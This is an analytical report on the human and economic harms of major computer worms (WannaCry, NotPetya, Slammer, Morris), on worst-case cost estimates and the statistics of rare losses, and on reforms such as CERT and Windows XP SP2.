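Over the week of the WannaCry attack, infected trusts cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected. English hospitals cancelled more than 160,000 in each of the neighbouring weeks, so WannaCry increased cancellations by about 8 percent. The lost activity was worth £5.9 million at the prices the NHS pays for treatment, excluding the cost of repairing computers.

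A&E departments across England recorded 310 deaths that week, compared with 303 to 360 in each of the four surrounding weeks. Ghafur and colleagues estimated that this was about 11 fewer than normal, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 48 fewer to 27 more, so the data do not rule out an increase in deaths.

The comparison between infected and uninfected trusts is similarly imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from 0.1 fewer to 0.1 more deaths per trust per day. The study's totals imply that about 28 infected trusts had A&E departments, so 0.1 more deaths a day at each would mean about 20 extra deaths in a week. At the national average of 0.3 deaths per trust per day, those trusts would normally have had about 59 deaths in a week. The study could therefore have missed a rise of about a third, though this estimate is rough because the published figures are rounded.

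It also counted only deaths in A&E, so it would have missed a patient who died on a ward because a test result came late, or who died a year later of a cancer that doctors should have found in May. If an ambulance was diverted from an infected hospital to an uninfected one and the patient died there, that death counted towards the comparison group and made the infected hospitals look safer.

Ghafur and colleagues acknowledge that mortality is a crude measure of harm. Their results make a very large rise in A&E deaths unlikely but can't show whether WannaCry killed a few people, or even a few dozen.

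### Emergency calls and cash machines

Slammer's effects on public services were shorter. CBS News' *Internet Worm Keeps Striking* reported that police and fire dispatchers outside Seattle worked with paper and pencil for hours. Their call centre served two suburban police departments and at least 14 fire departments. People could still get help, but dispatching it on paper was slower. Nobody appears to have studied whether the delay harmed anyone.

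Panko reports that most of Bank of America's 13,000 cash machines became unavailable. Some Continental Airlines flights were late because staff had to handle transactions on paper. The Boston medical centre whose network Slammer clogged wrote patients' orders on paper for about six hours.

The cash machine outages surprised officials, because banks were supposed to run the machines on private networks. Howard Schmidt, a White House adviser on computer security, told reporters that early reports suggested these networks shared some parts with the public internet. If so, Slammer's traffic could have stopped the machines without infecting them.

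Marcus Sachs, another White House official, told eWeek that the worm had done "no lasting damage" to infrastructure. This seems true of the equipment, but the weekend timing helped limit the disruption. On a weekday morning, more people would have needed the banks and airlines, and probably the hospital too.

### The Davis-Besse nuclear plant

Slammer also reached Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio run by FirstEnergy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003) reports that FirstEnergy's firewall blocked the port Slammer used, but a consultant had a direct line into the company's network that bypassed the firewall. The worm came in from the consultant's company and then spread to the plant's network. The engineers responsible for the plant's computers had not heard of Microsoft's patch.

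The worm's traffic slowed the plant's computers from the morning. By 4:50 PM operators had lost the Safety Parameter Display System, a screen that shows the reactor's most important readings together, and it stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. By 5:13 PM they had also lost the plant process computer, which was down for 6 hours and 9 minutes. The regulator accepted that this had "burdened" the operators but did not consider the event significant, because the systems that control and protect the reactor kept working.

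Operators also still had an analogue version of the safety display, which the worm could not affect, according to *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003). They had little to monitor because the plant had shut down in February 2002, after workers found a hole in the steel cap of the reactor vessel, and the reactor contained no fuel when Slammer arrived.

Edward Markey, a member of Congress, asked the regulator what would have happened at a running plant, and wrote that "future computer worms will not be polite enough to attack only defueled plants" (Markey, 2003). He suggested that the display existed because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where monitoring equipment had failed. According to a regulator's spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Nuke Plants Get Internet Warning*, operators use the two lost systems to follow pressure and temperature during accidents, but neither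 formally counts as safety equipment.

Slammer could not have caused an accident by itself, even at a running reactor, if the protection systems were as isolated as the regulator required. But operators need the display most when something else has already gone wrong, so a worm that disables it makes an unrelated fault more dangerous. Whether anyone is hurt then depends on whether such a fault happens during the outage.

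FirstEnergy suffered this combination seven months later, though Slammer was not involved. On 14 August 2003 the alarm computer in its electricity control room failed, as did the backup. *Blaster and the Great Blackout* (Schneier, 2003) describes how the operators did not realise what was happening on their power lines and could not contain the problem before it cascaded into a blackout across much of the north-eastern United States and part of Canada. Schneier asked whether Blaster, a worm then spreading through Windows computers, had contributed. Investigators later traced the alarm failure to a bug in the control room's own software. The blackout shows how much damage can follow when operators lose their view of a system that is still running, but it is not evidence of what worms have done.

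The Slammer worm blocked some commands at power utilities but caused no outages, according to an industry report cited by CBS News.

### NotPetya at hospitals, Chernobyl and Merck

NotPetya's effects lasted longer because staff had to rebuild the machines. The worm hit at least four hospitals in Kyiv, according to Andy Greenberg's article in *WIRED*. The best-documented hospital case is Heritage Valley, a health system in western Pennsylvania with two hospitals and 78 smaller sites.

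According to the US Justice Department, as quoted by TechTarget, Heritage Valley lost access to patient lists, medical histories and laboratory records. The computers used for cardiology, radiology, nuclear medicine and surgery were unavailable for about a week, and administrative systems for almost a month. Prosecutors called this a threat to public health and safety. Heritage Valley told the television station WPXI that it had switched to its procedures for working without computers and "continued care delivery until systems were restored".

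These statements can both be true, because a hospital can keep treating patients but do so less safely. Each side also had a reason for its emphasis, since the prosecutors were describing a crime and the hospital wanted patients to trust it. Heritage Valley is evidence that a hospital system can stay open for a week without its main computers, but not that its patients were unharmed, because neither statement gives figures for delayed operations, complications or deaths.

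At Chernobyl, staff disconnected Windows computers that had monitored radiation automatically and instead took readings by hand. Manual readings were tolerable because the last working reactor there had closed in 2000 and radiation around the site normally changes slowly. Davis-Besse, another nuclear plant, had also stopped generating electricity before a worm reached it.

A modern drug factory can't make vaccines without working computers. The NotPetya worm forced the American drug company Merck to halt production, and Merck told investors that it had borrowed doses of Gardasil 9 from a stockpile kept by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Gardasil 9 protects against human papillomavirus, which can cause cervical cancer. Merck attributed the loan partly to the shutdown and partly to unexpectedly high demand. The loan let Merck keep supplying the vaccine while its factories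 recovered, but the country had a smaller reserve until the company replaced the doses.

### What working by hand depended on

In most of these cases, people could do the essential part of the job without computers. Dispatchers wrote down addresses, nurses carried test results along corridors, and dockworkers at one of Maersk's terminals recorded containers on paper. Production stopped at Merck and later at the chip maker TSMC because people could not do the essential work without computers. A stockpile can make up for lost production for a time, and customers can often wait for chips, but a patient having a stroke needs treatment immediately.

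The length of an outage matters too, especially for systems that people need only in an emergency. Suppose something goes wrong in a plant about once every 1,000 hours, and operators then need a particular display to handle it safely. If a worm disables the display for five hours, the chance that they will need it during the outage is about 0.5 percent. If the outage lasts 30 days, the chance is about 51 percent. The 2003 outages at Davis-Besse and the Seattle call centre lasted hours, so the lack of any known disaster there is weak evidence about longer outages.

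Hospitals also relied on each other. Ambulances could bypass the Royal London Hospital, one of the capital's main trauma centres, because other hospitals could take the patients. Ghafur and colleagues estimate that if WannaCry had infected every trust, A&E departments would have seen about 21,000 fewer patients that week, compared with 3,800 in the actual outbreak. They warn that nobody knows how the health service would have coped. Many of those 21,000 people would have had no working hospital nearby, so the harm could have grown faster than the number of infected trusts.

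These backups work best when an outbreak is limited. A neighbouring hospital can't take diverted patients if it is disrupted too, and a national vaccine stockpile that can make up for one manufacturer's lost production might not be enough if five manufacturers stop.

### Deaths after other ransomware attacks

In June 2024 criminals used ransomware against Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests and other laboratory work for hospitals in south-east London. This was an attack on one company, not a worm outbreak, but it shows what can happen when an outage lasts longer and staff can't fully replace the lost service.

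Recovery from the Synnovis attack took months. NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* reports that the two most affected trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures. Together that is more than half of the estimated national total for WannaCry, though the WannaCry figure covers about a week. The trusts also could not match donated blood to individual patients. Like Merck, they had to draw on a reserve that others might need, in this case type O blood, which is safe for most people but comes from only some donors.

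In June 2025 a spokesperson for King's College Hospital told HSJ (2025), a trade journal for health managers, that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. The hospital's safety investigation found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result, which the hospital attributed to the attack.

The attack was therefore a contributing cause, though the hospital did not say that the patient would otherwise have survived. This is still much stronger evidence than a comparison of weekly totals, because investigators examined one person's care in detail, and a statistical study could not have identified a single death. The finding became public about a year after the attack, following a review of harm across the affected hospitals, local family doctors and two mental health trusts. The National Audit Office describes no comparable review after WannaCry, so the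 lack of a similar finding from 2017 is only weak evidence that no similar death occurred.

Research on ransomware in American hospitals supports the same conclusion. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, published in 2023, noted that there was little data on how such attacks affected patients. It examined two San Diego emergency departments that were free of ransomware while a nearby hospital group recovered from a 2021 attack. Ambulance arrivals at the two departments rose by about 35 percent, and the typical wait grew from 21 to 31 minutes. An attack can therefore harm patients at hospitals that were not attacked themselves.

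In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay measured deaths directly, using records from Medicare, the US insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. They focused on patients already in hospital when a ransomware attack began, because a hospital that diverts ambulances ends up with a different mix of new patients. Among those already admitted, the share who died in hospital rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The researchers estimated that ransomware attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

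That estimate rests on a small number of deaths in an elderly population, and the attackers often chose which hospitals to hit and disabled them for weeks. WannaCry's effects on English hospitals were shorter and probably milder. But a similar rise in deaths among ward patients at the infected trusts would not have shown up in the A&E figures that Ghafur and colleagues used.

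## What the outbreaks cost and how much worse they could have been

Nobody counted the patients whom worms harmed, and the financial costs are not much better known. There are plenty of published damage figures, but many come with no explanation of how they were calculated, and two figures for the same worm can differ by a factor of 100. Better studies exist for the two worms of 2017, and there are several estimates of what a worse version of each would have cost.

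### Why the damage figures are poor

Measuring what a worm cost would require loss figures from thousands of organisations in many countries, and most of those organisations have no duty to report them. It would also require estimates of the losses of customers and suppliers that the worm never infected. Even then it's unclear what to count, because a sale that one company loses to a rival is a loss to that company but not to the economy.

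Estimates of the SoBig worm's cost range from $500 million to $65 billion. *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a network operator's mailing-list post from June 2004, gives another estimate of $37.1 billion from the security firm mi2g. The firm also put the cost of MyDoom at $22.6 billion and Klez at $19.8 billion.

Halstead and Righetti trace many of the very large estimates from before 2005 to mi2g. The firm kept its model secret, and critics said that high numbers helped it attract media attention and customers. Its figures imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while losses in an annual survey of American organisations by the Computer Security Institute and the FBI grew only 1.6-fold. If mi2g's 1999 figure and the survey's growth rate are both right, attacks in 2003 cost about $4 billion instead of $120 billion. The survey missed many losses, but it used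 similar questions each year, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the total.

The mailing-list post also objects that many people already rebuilt their Windows computers a few times a year, so companies had budgeted for that work. This is a fair objection to the figures for worms that left files intact, but it is weaker for a wiper, because no company budgets for rebuilding all its computers in the same week.

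The popular figures for 2017 are not much better documented. Estimates of $4 billion and $8 billion for WannaCry both trace back to the cyber insurance company Cyence, but Halstead and Righetti could not find the original source or any calculation. The usual $10 billion estimate for NotPetya comes from Tom Bossert, then the White House homeland security adviser, and also has no public calculation.

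### What NotPetya cost

The best study of NotPetya's cost is *Pirates without Borders* (2020), by the US Federal Reserve economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva. They searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles for large listed companies that the worm had hit, and found eight with usable data. Those eight reported losses of about $1.8 billion in total, three-quarters of it at Merck ($670 million), FedEx ($400 million) and Maersk ($300 million). The advertising company WPP lost only $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated.

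The economists then compared the profits of 233 customers and 320 suppliers of these companies with those of unaffected companies of similar size in the same industry and country. Customers' annual profits as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points, a loss of $7.3 billion by a "conservative" estimate, or about $31 million each. Suppliers showed no significant effect. The damage was concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers, as one would expect if the stoppages had caused it.

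Adding the direct losses gives $9.1 billion in 2017 prices, close to Bossert's figure. But the customers' losses, which make up most of this total, are sensitive to the details of the analysis. The study's first version, which Roland (2020) reported on in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, put them at about twice the later figure.

The total could be too high because competitors gained some of the business that the victims lost. Some of those competitors may have been in the comparison group, which would make the affected customers' losses look larger. Some sales were only delayed, and the German company Beiersdorf reported that €35 million of sales had moved to the next quarter. The total could also be too low, because the study leaves out governments, hospitals and every company in Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. Halstead and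 Righetti estimate roughly $17 billion when they adjust for the missing victims.

Halstead and Righetti also made a separate estimate, starting from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya had cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP, or about $560 million. They divided this by the guess of 500,000 Ukrainian infections to get $1,100 per machine, then scaled that up for richer countries to get a world total of $2.6 billion. They trusted this total less than the Federal Reserve study, because nobody can check the minister's claim, and settled on a figure of about $10 billion.

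If the minister was right, Ukraine as a whole lost less money than Merck did. But comparing losses in dollars understates the harm to Ukraine. Wages and prices there were low, so the same disruption cost fewer dollars, and a lost dollar hurts a poor person more than a rich one.

### What WannaCry cost

Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate for WannaCry, so they made two estimates of their own. For an upper limit, they assumed each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, which gives about $4 billion. This is probably too high, since WannaCry did less damage to each machine. For the other estimate, they scaled up the £5.9 million of hospital activity that England's health service lost and got about $1 billion.

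The health service's losses are an unreliable basis for estimating the worldwide cost. Britain's health department put the cost to the service at £92 million, more than 15 times the other British estimate. In a footnote, Halstead and Righetti assume that WannaCry cost the same share of world output as it did of the health service's budget. Under that assumption, the two British estimates imply world totals of $4.4 billion and $68 billion. Their range of $1 billion to $4 billion is a reasonable judgement, but the data would allow a much wider one.

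### WannaCry without its kill switch

WannaCry had infected about 230,000 machines when Marcus Hutchins registered the web address that stopped it. Halstead and Righetti ask what would have happened if it had kept spreading, with the number of infections doubling every 1.2 hours or so. After t more hours, the number of infected machines would have been

N(t) = 230,000 × 2^(t/1.2)

The upper limit is 400 million, an estimate of how many computers in use ran Windows 8 or an older version. It assumes that none of them had Microsoft's patch, so it applies to an outbreak with neither the patch nor the kill switch.

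The table gives their results, then what the S-shaped epidemic curve would give from the same starting point. The last column assumes half of the machines had the patch.

| Extra hours | Infections with constant doubling | Damage at the same cost per machine | Infections on the S-curve, 400 million vulnerable | Infections on the S-curve, 200 million vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 737,000 | $6 billion | 730,000 | 730,000 |
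| 6 | 8 million | $66 billion | 7 million | 7 million |
| 12 | 248 million | $2.2 trillion | 150 million | 110 million |

Halstead and Righetti think the larger numbers are too high, partly because growth slows as a worm runs out of victims. But on the S-curve, that slowdown alone still leaves more than 100 million infections after 12 more hours. The main reason to expect fewer is that people would have reacted. Companies were already disconnecting machines and installing patches that afternoon. The extra 12 hours would also have run until about 3 AM UTC on Saturday, when many office computers in Europe were probably off.

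Damage may also grow more slowly than infections. A company that loses a tenth of its computers may have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less damage. Once someone has found a way to clean one machine, others can reuse the method. Halstead and Righetti conclude that these effects make damage above $100 billion less plausible. However, outside technicians like those who helped Maersk would have been scarce if hundreds of large companies had needed them at once, which makes higher damage more plausible.

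The doubling time is uncertain. Halstead and Righetti cite *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models* (Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that WannaCry spread exponentially. That study fitted its model to 15 recordings of WannaCry spreading in a virtual test network, not to data from the worldwide outbreak. It also found that infected machines paused for irregular periods between attacks, which the simple model ignores.

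A doubling time of 1.2 hours also doesn't fit the first seven hours well. At that rate, infections would have grown only 57-fold, so the worm would have had to start on about 4,000 machines. Starting from a single machine, it would have needed to double every 24 minutes. If it had kept doubling that fast, two more hours would have brought almost 8 million infections instead of 737,000.

### The 14 to 16 million prevented infections

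Two weeks after the switch took effect, Hutchins's employer, Kryptos Logic, estimated from requests to its sinkhole that the switch had averted between 14 and 16 million "infections and reinfections". A copy of the worm contacted the sinkhole when it first ran, and a machine infected before the switch took effect did so again at each restart. After filtering out other traffic, the company counted about 727,000 internet addresses of likely victims.

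Many of these addresses sent hundreds or tens of thousands of requests a day. Kryptos Logic inferred that many computers shared each address, as in an office network. But a single unpatched computer could also send many requests, because each copy of the worm quit after reaching the sinkhole and left the computer open to the next attack. The company puts the number of separate systems that the worm reached but did not disrupt at only 2 to 3 million.

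Halstead and Righetti use the company's claims to suggest that infections could have been 50 to 200 times higher without the switch. They get the lower end of that range by counting reinfections as new machines. The estimate of 2 to 3 million systems would give a multiple of about ten. The multiple could still be higher, because copies that reached the sinkhole did not go on to infect other computers, as they would have without the switch.

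### Other worst cases

NotPetya could have done more damage if it had spread between networks over the open internet, as WannaCry did. Halstead and Righetti estimate the cost of a worldwide version in two ways. If every country had lost 0.5 percent of its GDP, the share Ukraine's finance minister said Ukraine lost, the total would have been $408 billion. If the worm had ruined 5 percent of the world's 2 billion computers, and each had cost $500 to replace, the total would have been $50 billion, not counting lost business. (Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion, which doesn't match their inputs.) Both methods assume the worm would have reached as large a share of machines elsewhere as in Ukraine, where most businesses used the same tax program.

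According to the 2004 mailing-list post, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, who had both studied Slammer, estimated that a worst-case worm would cost between $52 billion and $103 billion.

The most detailed scenario is in CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019), a report that the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge helped produce. It imagines ransomware that arrives by email and encrypts nearly 30 million devices in 24 hours. The total loss is $85 billion in the mildest version, $159 billion if the ransomware attacks a second operating system, and $193 billion if it also infects more companies and wipes their backups. *Bashe attack* presents the scenario as a stress test, not a prediction, and says that even the worst version is not an upper limit. The estimates leave out public institutions.

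Wiping the backups barely affects the cost in this scenario. According to Halstead and Righetti's summary, the number of infected companies rises from 501,000 to 613,000 between the two more severe versions. The loss per infected company is about $317,000 with backups and $315,000 without them. The extra $34 billion seems to come from infecting more companies, although a different mix of large and small ones could hide some effect of losing the backups. Insurers pay more for lost data in the worst version, but the economic total hardly reflects the harder recovery.

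| Worst case | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Weaver and Paxson's worm, 2004 | $52–103 billion |
| Bashe scenarios, 2019 | $85–193 billion |
| WannaCry with 2 to 12 more hours and no patch | $6 billion to $2.2 trillion |
| Worldwide NotPetya, from Ukraine's GDP loss | $408 billion |
| Worldwide NotPetya, replacing computers only | $50 billion |
| Halstead and Righetti's overall judgement for 2017 | About $100 billion |

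Halstead and Righetti's $100 billion figure is a judgement that combines these methods. It is ten times the cost of NotPetya and up to 100 times that of WannaCry. The Bashe scenarios give it some support, but their losses are less than $3,000 per infected device, against about $15,000 for NotPetya. At NotPetya's loss per device, the loss from 30 million infected devices would be $450 billion.

### How often such worms occur

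Two data-damaging worms caused more than $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025. Halstead and Righetti calculate that the chance of such a worm was about 13 percent a year, assuming that chance was the same every year.

A rate estimated from only two events is very uncertain. By the standard statistical method for rare, independent events, two in 16 years are compatible with any true rate from 1.5 to 45 percent a year, or from one worm every 66 years to almost one every two. The two worms were also not independent, since both used EternalBlue within weeks of each other. Counting them as one episode halves the estimate to about 6 percent. The estimate also depends on the starting year. A count from 2002, after the SirCam worm, would give 8 percent.

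The chance was also probably not constant. It was probably low while the NSA kept its exploit secret, very high in the months after the leak, and lower again once most people had installed the patch. The 13 percent is closer to a measure of how often an exploit this powerful becomes available to someone willing to use it in a destructive worm. That frequency could rise quickly if such exploits became easier to make, as respondents to Halstead and Righetti's survey on AI expected.

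### Rare, very large losses

The average yearly loss is harder to estimate than the number of worms. WannaCry and NotPetya together cost about $11 billion, or $0.7 billion a year over 16 years. If there was also a 1 percent chance each year of a $100 billion worm, the expected yearly loss would rise by $1 billion, more than doubling. There would still be an 85 percent chance of seeing no such worm in 16 years, which is what the record shows.

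Cyber losses in general are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, extreme losses account for much of the total. In the data that *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) examines, 85 percent of events cost less than $2 million, but 0.17 percent cost more than $1 billion. The average loss is larger than 90 percent of the losses.

A common model for losses above some minimum m is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

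where a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Real losses can't be infinite, but in practice this means that the average of past losses never settles down, because sooner or later a new loss outweighs all the earlier ones.

Researchers disagree about whether α is above or below 1 for cyber losses. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds values below 1 in losses from 2008 to 2020 and warns that this could make the risk uninsurable. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) finds a value well above 1, which makes the average loss finite, though the variance is still infinite. It places cyber risk in the same range as natural catastrophes and concludes that insurers can cover it.

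The disagreement over α greatly changes the estimated risk of an extremely costly worm. Among worms that cost more than $1 billion, the model implies that 1 in 1,000 would cost more than $100 billion if α is 1.5, and 1 in 25 if α is 0.7. Both studies cover many kinds of cyber losses, so neither value necessarily applies to worms, and two worms are far too few to estimate α for worms alone.

### Near misses

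Judging outbreaks only by their outcomes also makes a near miss look like a success. WannaCry is recorded as costing between $1 billion and $4 billion. Suppose that on the morning of 12 May there was a one in ten chance that its makers had left out the web address check, and that without the check the worm would have cost $100 billion. The expected cost would then have been about $11 billion, even using the low estimate of $1 billion for the actual cost.

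A fair assessment of near misses would include the ways the outbreaks could have gone better, or not much worse, as well as the worse outcomes that are easier to imagine. The leak of EternalBlue was bad luck for defenders, and without it there might have been neither worm. If Hutchins had not registered the address, another researcher would probably have done so within hours. The version of WannaCry that appeared two days later without a working switch could not encrypt files. Nobody has reliable probabilities for these possibilities.

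The Morris worm, Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya did not cause a catastrophe, but those outcomes alone are not enough to confidently rule out even a 50 percent chance of catastrophe from each worm. At that level of risk, there would still have been a 6 percent chance that none of the four caused one. Other evidence, such as how few computers each worm could infect, makes a risk that high implausible.

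### Studying only a past that people survived

People can learn from a disaster only if someone survives to study it. The fact that no disaster has killed everyone is not evidence that the risk is small, because anyone alive to look back would find the same thing whether the risk was large or small.

This problem hardly affects estimates for worms. People would have survived a worm that did $1 trillion in damage and recorded it, so the absence of one between 1988 and 2025 makes an annual chance above about 8 percent unlikely. The problem becomes serious when someone uses the worms to argue that society can recover from any fast automated harm. A harm that ended society's ability to recover could not appear among the past cases, so even a perfect record of recovery would not be evidence of how likely such a harm is.

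### Economic loss or collapse

Advocates of resilience can reply that even the worst cases were economic losses. World output in 2017 was about $82 trillion, so a $100 billion worm would have cost 0.12 percent of a year's output, and the worst Bashe scenario 0.24 percent. Even the $2.2 trillion figure, which Halstead and Righetti reject as too high, is less than 3 percent, and economies have recovered from larger losses.

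This reply is persuasive for worms like those of 2017. WannaCry could attack at most about a fifth of the world's computers, so even without the kill switch or the patch, roughly 1.6 billion machines would have kept working, and people could have used them to help restore the rest.

But the cost models add little support to the reply, because they assume recovery instead of testing it. In the Bashe scenario, clean-up costs $350 per device, and companies restore their critical systems first and their remaining machines over the next year. Halstead and Righetti multiply the number of infections by a cost per machine taken from outbreaks in which most large victims could rebuild. Neither calculation includes a point at which so many hospitals, banks, power companies and repair firms are down together that they can no longer help each other recover, so both will produce a finite cost however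 many machines the worm infects.

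## Reforms that followed, and whether they lasted

Worst-case estimates of this kind depend on the defences a worm would meet, which people changed after each wave of outbreaks. The changes included emergency response teams, a criminal conviction, safer default settings in Windows and new exclusions in insurance policies.

### Response teams after the Morris worm

In November 1988 many people who found the worm on their computers did not know whom to tell. GAO found that nobody was responsible for the internet as a whole. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice about fixes and, with no Unix expert on site, struggled to judge which advice to trust.

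The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) about two weeks after the outbreak. It had a five-person coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University and more than 100 outside specialists on call. DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organisation could have experts on every kind of computer, so the centre would coordinate people who worked elsewhere. CERT could recommend fixes, but it had no authority to make anyone install them.

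Other organisations soon created their own teams, which had trouble working together across languages, time zones and technical conventions. Another worm, called Wank, exposed the problem in October 1989. The following year the teams formed a network, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). According to FIRST, its members later included companies, universities, governments and armed forces.

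The emergency response teams set up after the 1988 Morris worm addressed the confusion seen in that outbreak, but Slammer spread too fast for any of them to contain, and a private researcher stopped WannaCry. Coordination is more useful against slower threats such as Conficker, and for distributing fixes during a clean-up.

GAO also criticised software makers. More than a month after the Morris worm, several had reportedly still not supplied patches for the mail and finger flaws. One large vendor said a single fix could require about 12 different patches, because it sold several types of computer with several versions of Unix. Sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars, and the vendor did not know who all its customers were.

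A timely patch did not protect every machine. In October 1988 the University of California at Berkeley distributed a fix for a flaw in a file-transfer program. Over the next two months, intruders used the flaw to enter computers at Mitre Corporation and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Mitre had patched many of its machines, but not the one the intruders found. Livermore had patched its Berkeley machines but was waiting for another vendor to supply a fix for the rest.

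GAO recommended an interagency group to set security policy for the whole internet. Such a group could have pressured vendors, but somebody would still have had to install each patch by hand.

### The conviction of Robert Morris

GAO doubted that existing law covered worms. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punished unauthorised access that caused damage or prevented the authorised use of a computer. It was unclear whether a program that arrived by email had gained unauthorised access, or whether slowing a computer down counted as preventing its use.

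Morris became the first person convicted by a jury under the act, according to Threatpost's *The Story of the First Internet Worm*. In 1990 a judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that prosecutors should have had to prove he meant to cause damage. The Second Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that they had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access.

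That interpretation matters because people who write worms often misjudge what the worms will do. Morris had tried to keep his program from using much computing time. If the court had required intent to cause damage, someone could have released a worm recklessly and then cited mistakes in its design as a defence.

The court also rejected Morris's claim that he had merely exceeded his authorised access. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and was entitled to send mail to other computers, but he had used flaws in the mail and finger programs to get into machines where he had no account.

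The case settled much of the legal uncertainty, but there is little sign that it deterred later worm writers. Many more worms appeared over the next 15 years. A court can punish only people whom investigators identify and police can arrest. Nobody has identified who wrote Slammer or Witty, and the officers charged over NotPetya worked for the Russian state.

### Microsoft's changes to Windows

In January 2002, after the Code Red and Nimda worms, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's employees a memo titled "Trustworthy Computing", telling them to put security ahead of new features. Slammer struck a year later through a database program that Microsoft had released before the memo. Better programming practices make new software safer without fixing the old software that customers are already running.

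Another worm, Blaster, infected at least 100,000 Windows machines in the summer of 2003. In *The Blaster Worm*, Bailey, Cooke and colleagues (2005) found that the worm was still active two years later, despite a removal tool from Microsoft and an "antiworm" meant to clean infected machines.

In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing its patches together on the second Tuesday of each month. Jenkins, Kalligeros and colleagues (2020) explain in *Anyone Else Seeing this Error?* that a Tuesday release left administrators Monday to deal with anything that had broken over the weekend. Attackers adapted to the schedule. They compare the new files with the old ones to find the flaw, then attack computers whose owners have not yet installed the patch, which is why administrators call the day after a release "Exploit Wednesday".

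Microsoft made a bigger change in August 2004 with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. It had reworked this update in response to the security problems of the previous summer, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft 106 Million Downloads of Windows XP SP2* (2004). The update turned on a firewall by default and made Windows download and install patches automatically unless the user opted out. Four years earlier, Windows ME had offered automatic updates only to users who opted in.

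The firewall provided protection that patches could not, because it can block an incoming connection even if nobody has discovered the flaw that connection would exploit.

### The rise from 5 to 90 percent

Jenkins and colleagues report that the new default raised the patching rate on Windows XP from 5 to 90 percent, citing a 2006 study by Gkantsidis, Karagiannis and Vojnović. Halstead and Righetti use the same figures for the share of users who were up to date.

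The 90 percent figure is hard to reconcile with how many people had the service pack in its first year. *Windows XP SP2 Penetration Hits 60 Percent* (Bekker, 2005) reports that Microsoft had distributed 218 million copies by July 2005, equal to 59 percent of the roughly 371 million installations of Windows XP. If 90 percent of the machines with the service pack were up to date and the old rate of 5 percent applied to the rest, about 55 percent of all XP machines were up to date.

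The number of copies only roughly indicates how many machines were protected, because a company could use one copy on many computers and a home user might download it twice. Adoption may also have risen by the time of the 2006 study. The 90 percent figure most likely refers to computers that had the new default, and it is still a remarkable result for a change of setting.

Companies were slower than home users to install Service Pack 2. In a study by AssetMetrix Research Labs, reported in eWeek's *Push Is Coming to Shove for XP SP2 Deployment*, only 24 percent of the Windows XP machines had it. After customers asked for time to prepare, Microsoft had suspended automatic deployment for eight months.

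If the firewall makes a machine unreachable for a random-scanning worm, then in the epidemic model, protecting 59 percent of potential victims makes the doubling time 2.4 times as long. Protecting 24 percent makes it only 1.3 times as long. As with patches, either level of protection would spare many machines but would not give people time to respond to a worm as fast as Slammer.

InternetNews' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?* (2005) quotes Microsoft as claiming that users with the service pack were "13 to 15 times less likely" to be infected by some of the most common malicious programs than users of earlier versions of XP. Part of that gap may exist because people who install updates are probably more careful in other ways. Still, the gap is so large that the service pack probably accounts for some of it.

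### Why major worms became rare

BBC News reported that F-Secure saw half as many virus outbreaks in 2005 as in the year before. Yet the number of malicious programs had grown by an average of 40 percent over the previous two years, so attackers had not lost interest.

Some observers credited better defences with the decline of worms. In *The End of the Worm Era*, the columnist Seltzer argued that defence was advancing faster than attack, and noted that even most of the cheapest home routers now included a firewall. An article carried by HITB compared the decline to how Windows 95 had killed off boot-sector viruses, an older kind of malicious program.

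The timing only partly fits this explanation. The same article dated the lull from the Sasser outbreak in May 2004, three months before Service Pack 2 came out. But three quiet months could easily be chance, and Microsoft had already introduced monthly patches and email filtering.

The filters may have mattered more than the firewall, because most major worms before 2005 spread by email. Halstead and Righetti cite Microsoft's statement in 2004 that its filter caught more than 90 percent of unwanted messages. If each victim of an email worm would otherwise infect five others on average, filters that remove 90 percent of the worm's messages reduce that average to 0.5, and the outbreak dies out. This assumes that nearly everyone uses a filter and that it recognises the worm in time.

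A rival explanation for the decline in large outbreaks is that attackers had changed. Mikko's *Wrapping up the year* (2005), on F-Secure's blog, attributed the decline to professional criminals, who preferred small, targeted attacks to the large outbreaks that hobbyists had started. It concluded that "while the situation seems to be getting better, it's actually getting worse". Schneier's *Attack Trends* (2005) described the same move from seeking notoriety to seeking money. iTnews' *End of 2005 sees virus count rise with ‘alarming force’* (2005) reported that attempts to trick online banking customers were increasing while network worms became less severe.

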